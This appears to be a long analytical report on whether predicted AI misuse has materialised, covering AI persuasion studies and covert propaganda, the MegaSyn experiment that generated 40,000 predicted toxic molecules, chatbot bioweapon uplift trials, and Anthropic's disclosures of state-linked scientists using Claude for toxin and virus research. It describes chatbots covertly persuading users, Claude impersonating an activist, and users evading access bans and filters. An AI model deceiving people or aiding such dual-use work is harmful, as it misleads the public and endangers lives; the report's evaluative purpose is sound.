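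The Breakout Scale mostly measures exposure, so a broadcast that thousands of people hear but nobody believes can score higher than a private conversation that changes someone's vote.

### What happens when people listen

Experiments can measure belief directly, and in experiments AI persuades very well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and did not know whether their partner was human. AI moved them further than every group of people it faced:

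- 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public
- 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament
- 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions
- 5.9 points further than professional canvassers

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

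The AI was more persuasive than the debaters largely because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

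Getting facts wrong doesn't seem to make AI much less persuasive, but the AI made an average of 37 factual claims per conversation, and a fake account posting short comments has no room for that many. In short comments, AI may be no more persuasive than a skilled person, only much cheaper, as was roughly the case with phishing emails. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single AI-written message. Most of the operations Anthropic described relied on one-way messages.

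Other experiments suggest that the result was not a quirk of one study. In surveys of 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it.

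Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections reversed the rise in belief, and that telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Participants who had talked to a model promoting a theory barely changed what they wrote in mock social media posts. This matters because propaganda that persuades one person at a time spreads much further if that person repeats it.

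The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI had also raised more than three times as much as the canvassers when asking people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. A shift of 1.9 points is still impressive for one conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, though it is much smaller than the headline result.

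### Getting them to listen

The participants in those studies had agreed to take part and were paid for their time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary chatbot use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

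Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On the more detailed attitude scale, the conversation's effect was still about ten times as large.

The open conversation worked in both studies, so this doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. The results seem to differ because of how much argument people heard. Most people rarely bring up a given economic policy with a chatbot, and a covert persuader can't raise it constantly without being detected. Velez and colleagues concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

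That seems right for most outside propagandists, who don't control the chatbots people use, but it is less reassuring about the companies that do. A one-point shift is trivial for one person, but it could decide a close election if a popular chatbot moved all its users in the same direction. The experiment also covered only one policy, and a covert persuader might have more chances on a subject that people discuss with chatbots every day.

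The 2026 American midterms give a rough idea of how hard it is to get an audience. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. This was open campaigning, not misuse, but it also depended on getting strangers to reply. According to Tadepalli, one campaign got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. If everyone who replied moved by 12.9 points, like the participants in the British experiments, and no one else moved, the average shift among all the targeted voters would be about a fifth of a point, and less after a few months.

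Tadepalli goes further and argues that the election results themselves count against AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertising, and Republicans paid for about 90% of it, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This argument is weak because many things affect an election, the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements, and advertisements don't test how well AI persuades people in conversation. The result makes an enormous effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

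In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments mostly tested arguments, while the covert operations relied on lies about who was speaking. Supporters of the exiled Iranian group had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants were talking to strangers, and people may well give more weight to someone they know. None of these experiments tested that, so they could understate the danger of impersonation even if they overstate the danger of argument.

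### Score

Propaganda had reached the third level of the outcome scale, "AI assisted people", by 2024 at the latest. The Bangladeshi operation raises it to the fourth, "AI carried out steps itself", because its software had Claude invent news in fixed batches and then scheduled the videos with little human involvement. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", but Anthropic found no evidence of a wider audience.

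The case of the impersonated activist is the best argument for the top level, "documented harm". As far as Anthropic knows, his contacts did not realise that they were talking to an AI-assisted account, and the operators compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. That is a real wrong, but in 2019 people feared that the public would be misled on a large scale, and nobody has shown that a covert AI operation did that.

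The warnings that propagandists would use AI were therefore right. The evidence so far favours the sceptics about its effect, mainly because the operations had trouble finding an audience. Researchers have measured how much AI can change the opinions of people who agree to talk with it, but the disclosures about real operations report posts, accounts and views, not changes in opinion.

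## Has AI-generated toxic chemistry been used to harm anyone?

As of October 2026, there is no public account of an attack or plot using an AI-designed chemical. By contrast, people were using AI for real phishing, hacking and propaganda within a few years of the laboratory work on those uses. In the best-known chemical demonstration, now five years old, drug-design software proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The people known to have acted on it are mostly officials and arms control experts.

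### The invitation from Spiez

Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Every two years, it and the university ETH Zurich hold a conference where scientists, companies and arms control officials discuss whether new research could weaken the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that many participants rethought their work when they had to consider what harm it could do.

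For the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to explain how someone could misuse its technology. The staff had never considered the question. They worked mostly on computers and saw security as a concern for people who handle germs or poisons.

*The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security* (Ekins, 2024) reproduces the email that began the experiment. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, sent it to a colleague, Fabio Urbina, on 27 August 2021, sixteen days before the conference. He asked for examples of misuse and suggested VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents ever made. Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt the signals between nerves and the rest of the body. Ekins thought of VX because the company already had a Pentagon-funded project on how the human body breaks down pesticides and nerve agents.

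The company's software, MegaSyn, proposes and scores new molecules. It normally rewards molecules that other models predict will act on the intended target in the body, and penalizes those they predict will be toxic. For the conference, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead and steered the search towards substances like VX.

The run needed only a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The 40,000 results included VX and other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of them. The software scored many of the unfamiliar molecules as more toxic than VX. Urbina told the magazine that the experience felt "a little surreal" because it was so much like the company's ordinary work.

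### What the researchers kept back

Urbina and Ekins published the experiment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Their co-authors were Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, an arms control expert at Spiez Laboratory. They withheld the molecules and some details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see those details.

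In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, slides from a later talk, Ekins recalls that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission and that the editor and reviewers cut more details than the authors had already withheld. The journal then published the article by accident, before telling the authors. According to *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post on Ekins's website, people emailed the company to ask for the molecules. The company refused to share them.

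As with the GPT-4 hacking agents, this secrecy meant outsiders could not check the result. But secrecy is much easier to justify for a long list of possible poisons than for a set of practice websites.

Von Csefalvay argued that almost anyone who designs drugs by computer knows that software for avoiding toxicity can also be used to look for it, and could make the change in a few hours with about $100 of computing. He called the paper an example of "trivial genius". If he was right, the cuts hid very little from specialists, but they may still have kept the finished results from people who could not have produced them, including whoever wrote those emails.

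### What the software had actually predicted

Nobody made or tested any of the new molecules, and the researchers did not check whether anyone could make them. The claim that many were deadlier than VX was a computer's estimate, and Sciencebase's *Whoops! AI might have invented 40000 new toxic nerve agents* pointed out that the estimate could be wrong for every molecule.

The appearance of VX is the best evidence that the software was on the right track. The company called it "validation and a stopping point" in the post on Ekins's website. Drug designers often test software by checking whether it finds a molecule they already know. MegaSyn had passed a similar test with a potential medicine, when the company looked for safer relatives of the psychedelic drug ibogaine. The best 50 of the 100,000 candidates it generated included a compound that other chemists had already made and tested.

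In the VX case, though, the researchers had deliberately steered the search towards VX-like substances. *Scientific American* reports that they did not enter the exact structure of VX, so finding it was still an achievement, but a smaller one than if the search had been unguided. Finding a known poison is also only weak evidence that the program's predictions about the unfamiliar molecules were correct.

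One reason to distrust the toxicity scores is that the new molecules lay well outside the range of those the toxicity model was trained on, which were mostly more ordinary chemicals. A model's predictions are usually less reliable for molecules unlike its training data. The researchers nonetheless presented this gap as a striking result.

Many of the molecules resembled VX, and close relatives of a nerve agent are more likely than most chemicals to be dangerous, whatever a model predicts. Even if only one in a hundred were as toxic as its score suggested, the list would contain 400 new poisons. But an attacker could identify them only by making and testing candidates, at considerable personal risk.

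The press made the molecules sound stranger than they probably were. Even Bassil, who was sceptical about the danger, wrote in an essay for Asimov Press that some of them did not resemble any known chemical weapon. But in the summary of a follow-up paper, the researchers wrote of VX and "tens of thousands of analogs", meaning variations on it.

The researchers also overstated their result in one place. They wrote that a machine that creates a deadly chemical weapon on its own was "entirely feasible", based on their experiment and other people's work on automated chemistry, but their experiment had covered only proposing molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review published in October 2026, gives a fairer description. It concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect drug-design software and how many candidates the search would produce, but not that any particular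 candidate was toxic.

### Why known poisons were enough

Many experts doubted that an attacker would have gained much even if every prediction had been correct. Von Csefalvay considered the existing nerve agents lethal enough and thought the chance of an AI-designed one ever becoming a practical threat was "very, very low". He also thought a new nerve agent would not defeat medical treatment, because the standard antidotes counteract what these poisons do in the body, whichever one the victim has absorbed.

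Brackmann and colleagues accepted the critics' main argument, that an attacker would find a traditional agent easier to make than a new one, and cited Marc-Michael Blum's reply to the experiment, "No chemical killer AI (yet)". They still called the experiment a wake-up call. Their agreement with the critics is notable because Invernizzi, one of the paper's co-authors, had helped publish the warning six months earlier.

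The argument that nobody wants a new nerve agent is weaker than the argument that nobody needs one, because at least one government has wanted new ones. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok agents late in the Cold War, when it already had other nerve agents, and poisoners have since used Novichoks in Britain and elsewhere. Von Csefalvay accepted that attackers would be interested in a chemical that escaped existing controls or detection, but he thought the models of 2022 could not help with that.

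He also argued that governments and well-funded groups had been able to use tools for this kind of search for years, with little result. The only novelty he could name from recent decades was the way assassins might have used a nerve agent to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and no AI had designed that agent. This is reasonable evidence about the period before 2022, though a secret weapons programme would not have announced its discoveries.

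### From a molecule to a weapon

The security scholar Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, raised a separate doubt, stressing that predicting a molecule is far from making it and learning how it behaves. Producing a chemical weapon and surviving the work is difficult even with known substances, and Kosal thought it would be harder with new ones because nobody has studied their properties.

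If Kosal is right, an attacker could be worse off with a new molecule suggested by a computer than with a known agent. Instead of relying on decades of other people's experience, they would have to discover whether the substance is stable, can be handled, and works at all. According to von Csefalvay, weapon designers may even prefer a weaker agent that they can produce reliably, so a list ranked by predicted toxicity is a poor guide to what they would choose.

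Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told *Scientific American* that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University partly disagreed. She thought producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up developing a weapon.

Fertig's point would be stronger if difficulty finding candidates had slowed weapons programmes. Critics argue that it had not, and the researchers offered no evidence that it had. At least for nerve agents, AI made only the easiest part of the job easier, unlike with software exploits.

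That may not last. In 2024 Ekins told a US government seminar that ChatGPT was not good at this kind of chemistry, because it had not learned from the right data and its advice on making things was too generic. As of February 2026, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of AI in chemistry, still listed specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and hands-on expertise as limits on the danger, but added that general-purpose models were gradually overcoming these barriers. The expertise barrier will probably weaken first, because a model can answer a struggling chemist's questions but cannot supply a laboratory or a restricted ingredient.

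### The researchers' replies

Ekins and his colleagues answered their critics several times and conceded most of the factual points. The post on Ekins's website called the work "incredibly preliminary" and repeated that they had not made or tested anything. It said they could have gone further but did not think they should. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told *Scientific American* that this was the right decision because, once they had shown that a threat might exist, they had a duty not to develop it.

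This leaves a gap in the evidence that no responsible researcher is likely to fill. A security company can test an exploit on its own computers without hurting anyone, whereas the equivalent test in chemistry would mean making a new nerve agent. Critics could fairly say that the danger was unproven, but they could not reasonably expect these researchers to prove it.

In July 2022 the four published a one-page letter, *A teachable moment for dual-use*, in the same journal. Ekins makes a related argument in his slides, that earlier controversies over dual-use research, meaning research that can serve both good and harmful ends, had all involved physically making something, such as a reconstructed virus, and theirs had not. Safety rules tend to apply to laboratories and materials, so a company that works on computers may never come across them. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not come across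 them, even though it had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, so its surprise is quite good evidence for its argument.

*AI in drug discovery* (2023), the longer follow-up by the same four researchers, gives more details of the experiment and compares their position with that of other scientists who built powerful technologies without understanding how people might misuse them. They wrote it to continue the discussion, not to settle whether the molecules were toxic. That question is still open, according to the October 2026 review.

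The two sides disagreed less about the chemistry than about how to respond to it. The researchers wanted the field to think about misuse and proposed some controls. Von Csefalvay replied that they had not shown a problem existed, and that alarming headlines could lead to rules that hindered medical research without stopping a determined attacker. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought regulation might be premature.

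The headlines certainly helped sharpen the dispute. The article came out a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and according to the post on Ekins's website, it would probably have received less attention at another time. Ekins has since expressed doubts too, asking in later slides whether the work should have happened at all and whether restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

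### Looking for a real case

The researchers' later talks and the 2026 reviews don't mention anyone making one of these molecules, or a similar one, as a weapon. The chemical attacks that Brackmann and colleagues had in mind in 2022, in Syria's civil war and in several assassinations and attempted assassinations, involved substances developed decades earlier.

These accounts come from scientists, journalists and an AI company. A search of court files and police records might turn up a small or failed plot that none of them mentions, though even that search could miss a state programme. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that no case is known, but not the stronger claim that none has occurred.

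The emails asking for the molecules are the closest thing to a response from would-be users. The senders and their motives are unknown. Some emails may have come from chemists who wanted to check the predictions, or from people who were curious. A request for dangerous information can be a warning sign, but that alone is not a good reason to treat these emails as attempted misuse.

### Two accounts that worked on toxins

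The closest public parallel is in Anthropic's September 2026 report, which describes two researchers who used Claude for computational work on toxins. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, so the chemistry differed from the VX experiment's. As in that experiment, though, both researchers used computers to design or alter molecules that could be either medicines or poisons.

The first researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components from several groups of animals, then a system for generating improved versions of them. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But the catalogue also included starting points for paralytic molecules, some based on toxins whose export many countries restrict. The work was part of a state-supported programme, and international assessments had raised concerns about that state's interest in this class of toxins.

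The second researcher redesigned various toxins for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. This researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague.

Anthropic banned both accounts in May 2026, saying the users were in places where it does not offer its services. It described them as working scientists and said it was not claiming that they intended harm. It did not name the countries, institutions or substances, so outsiders cannot judge the cases independently.

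The vague progress reports look suspicious, but scientists also conceal unpublished work for ordinary reasons, such as fear that a competitor will publish first. The medical aims are believable too. Anthropic cites botulinum toxin, which several countries pursued as a weapon and which doctors now use in tiny amounts to treat migraines and muscle spasms. But a medical aim does not rule out a military one. Anthropic points out that many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because nobody had told them its real purpose.

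Anthropic's safeguards let most of this work through, and the company says that was by design. It built the filter mainly to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons. A filter that blocked research on new toxins would also block research on new painkillers, because the requests can look the same. The report's three other biological cases concern viruses, and the filter stopped some of that work.

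These cases show that state-supported scientists want to use AI to design molecules with obvious dual uses. Von Csefalvay's claim that nobody was eager for a new nerve agent may still be true, but extending it to toxins in general would be unwise.

### Score

AI-designed toxic chemistry stays at the first level of the outcome scale, "no observed attempt", because a real-world counterpart has to be a deliberate act of misuse, and the only organisation that has seen the evidence in the toxin cases does not allege one. Someone who puts a lot of weight on the secrecy and state support in those cases might choose the second level, "attempt or interest". That score would be right if investigators established that either programme had a military purpose.

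The critics' forecast has therefore held up well so far. They expected no practical threat from molecules like these, and none has become public. But the public record would look the same whichever of their reasons was correct. The molecules may not be toxic, attackers may have been content with older poisons, or someone may have tried to make one of the molecules and failed. Each explanation has different implications for what better AI might change.

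### What officials did

The experiment had a much clearer effect on governments than on attackers. The researchers briefed the White House's science office the same month they published. In June 2022 Ekins spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. Talks to American defence researchers followed, and Ekins's slides list a phone call with the FBI.

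The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, also took an interest and, together with the international chemists' body IUPAC, invited Ekins to a workshop on AI in chemistry in The Hague that June. The convention requires its members to keep new science under review, so a workshop to learn about the problem was a natural first step, though it did not change any rules.

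The OPCW may not have needed new rules to make such a weapon illegal, because the convention already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including one not yet invented. Inspectors decide what to monitor using the convention's lists of particular chemicals, and a new poison could in principle fall outside them. But a slide in Ekins's 2024 talk cites the follow-up paper for the statement that "all compounds" belong to a category already on those lists. It is unclear whether that means all 40,000 or only the ones in the accompanying picture. If it means all 40,000, the molecules the software generated did not reveal a gap in the treaty.

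By 2023 the researchers had made ten recommendations, mostly about awareness and access. These included more ethics training, keeping a person in charge of the process, and waiting lists that would let companies check users before giving them powerful tools. Three years later, after the toxin cases, Anthropic similarly concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities was through programmes for trusted users.

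Such checks can work only where a company controls the software. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had not licensed MegaSyn, its commercial software, to anyone when the article came out, but the researchers acknowledged that it was similar to free tools that anyone could download. For those tools, Von Csefalvay's complaint that controls would not stop a capable adversary is hard to answer. Access checks may do more good with the leading general-purpose models, which run on their developers' own computers and could help with the later, harder steps.

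There is no evidence that all this activity explains the lack of attacks. The critics expected the same outcome even if officials had done nothing. Scientific American quoted Lentzos's more modest hope that the research would be "a useful springboard for policy development", and it did quite well by that standard.

It is less certain whether governments drew the right lesson. If the critics are correct, the greater danger still comes from chemical weapons that people already know how to make, and the most useful protection is to find and destroy existing stocks. Members of the convention have destroyed more than 99% of the stockpiles they declared. But Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* (October 2026) that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

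## Have chatbot tests about biological weapons and bombs had real counterparts?

The tests about bombs have had real counterparts. Since January 2025, people have used chatbots to research several real attacks, although it is seldom clear that the answers made any difference. There is no public case of anyone making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. In the closest cases, which Anthropic disclosed, working scientists used Claude for research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm.

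In early 2024, people planning an imaginary biological attack did about as well without AI as with it. By 2026, researchers had found that AI made untrained people about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems at a computer, but no more likely to complete the work in a real laboratory.

### The first tests

In 2023, three groups of three or four non-scientist students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots to help them plan how to obtain a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) reports that the chatbots gave them relevant information.

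Every group had a chatbot, so the exercise could not show whether the students would have learned as much from a search engine alone, which they were also free to use. Soice and colleagues acknowledged this and called it a qualitative classroom exercise. They thought publishing was a tolerable risk because the pathogens within the students' reach were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one. That is a sensible reason to publish, but it also means the students had not come very close to a pandemic weapon.

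*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial at RAND, an American research organisation, in which small teams planned a biological attack over several weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, lists 15 teams and a p-value of 0.64 for the RAND trial. This means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

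OpenAI published its own trial the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It asked 100 biology experts and students about the stages of creating a biological threat and let some of them use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was too small to be conclusive. The public worry was mostly about beginners, but the experts gained more, perhaps because they knew what to ask, though the differences are uncertain enough that this could also be luck.

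Some readers took these results as proof that the models had no effect. A post on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's inconclusive gain was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. RAND described its own result as showing that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. That description is fair only with a strong emphasis on "measurably", because fifteen teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

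Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that RAND and OpenAI might both have overstated their reassuring conclusions. RAND had tested only whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI only whether they could find key information. Neither had tested whether a chatbot could help someone in a laboratory fix an experiment that wasn't working.

### Is public information enough?

OpenAI also noted that information about biological threats was "relatively easy" to find online without AI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* reported. This applies Kapoor and colleagues' point about marginal risk to biology.

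Anthropic replied to this argument in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). It pointed out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website can't help a person who gets stuck. It also reported new results from a test in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans on paper. People with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet.

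*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* puts the gain at 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. An earlier Anthropic trial, with 30 experts and the older Claude 3, found no significant gain. The trials were not identical, so their design may explain some of the change. But better models very likely explain at least some of it, because Claude improved a great deal on tests of biological knowledge between the trials.

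The best evidence against the "already public" argument is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a range of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people who could only use the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Both groups could look up public information, so access to it evidently doesn't ensure that novices can find what they need, understand it and apply it to a problem.

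Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts on four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices with AI scored higher on three. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so the result does not mean that novices with AI would outperform experts who also had it. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many novices didn't know how to get the best answers from the models or didn't recognise good answers.

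Most of the problem sets consisted of multiple-choice or short-answer questions, so a person can score well on them without making anything. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work, and the laboratory trials so far support that.

### Novices in a real laboratory

The first laboratory trials were tiny. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but both groups did surprisingly well. In a 2025 pilot with ten people, the AI group did slightly better, but the trial was too small to prove anything.

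*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger experiment. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal lab experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the people who judged their work did not know who had used AI.

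The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Almost nobody did, and the forecasts made beforehand were far too high:

| Completed the core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

(Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events.) The AI group did worse by only one person, so the difference means very little.

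AI looked more helpful on other measures. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked were reached by more people in that group. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

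The trial is a weak measure of uplift. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. It is much more reassuring about the fear that a chatbot could turn an untrained person into a capable virologist. About 95% of the people with AI failed, even though the researchers had supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and had split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange all of that and then join the steps together.

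The trial also gave reason to doubt that test scores are a good guide to danger. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a co-author of the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices given AI had access to o3 but still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Their opinion of AI's usefulness fell over the weeks, while the participants who were not allowed to use it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

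### Why the novices failed

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. They found that a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from laboratory work and find hard to write down, did not fully explain why so many novices had failed. Many biosecurity experts think tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, and the failures had seemed to confirm this.

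Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined one of the core tasks, in which participants made some choices on paper and then did the work by hand. Many failures that had looked like problems with the handwork followed from wrong choices. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the materials right, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 began their last attempt with choices that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, a respectable rate for beginners.

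Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models had often given wrong advice about those choices, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the worst mistakes. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This assumption is generous, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. The estimate also covers only one of three core tasks, and better advice might not have helped with the others. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a permanent limit.

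Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that hands-on skill is a weaker obstacle than critics believe. They separate routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years to develop and includes working out why a new kind of experiment has failed. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter a yearly biological engineering competition.

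The distinction is useful, but most of those students had teachers, while the novices in Hong and colleagues' study had none. The results partly support both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners, but hardly anyone got through the whole sequence. The cell-growing result also complicates the case against AI. If people can easily pick up laboratory skills without it, the danger may be greater than critics think, but less of it comes from chatbots.

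It is also uncertain how much a better laboratory result would matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They evidently thought that the trial leaves out most of the obstacles between a novice and an outbreak, though even a doubling would be serious for an event that could kill so many people.

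Few tests of newer models answer this question. In November 2026, the American AI company Reflection described a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, and had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. Beam's users scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no comparison group using only the internet. It is better suited to judging how much risk Beam adds beyond models already available. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage. The US Government Accountability Office also reported a test of four chatbots that November.

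Anthropic no longer relies on reassuring results from older models. In its September 2026 report, it wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not say the same of its current models. Anthropic lacked the evidence to rule out that the current models could give such help, which does not show that they are dangerous.

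### The virus researchers

The same report describes five biological cases, including the two on toxins. The other three involve viruses, and in all of them the users reached Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it, or through resellers that hid who they were.

The first case came to light in May 2026, when Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of severe pain, in ways that might help it spread and escape immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they intended to do the work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit the project's research documents, and Anthropic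 inferred from them that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plan was at an early stage, but Anthropic thought the research group probably had access to the virus. The researcher used only older, weaker models because filters on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical.

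The last virus case concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, write a whole grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Knowing what weakens a virus is useful for making vaccines, but someone who wanted a dangerous virus could use the same knowledge to decide what to preserve.

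Anthropic took these cases as evidence that researchers tied to certain states want its models for work with obvious dual uses, and will hide who they are to get access. As with the toxin researchers, it did not claim that the users intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats that Claude was helping to create. In 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

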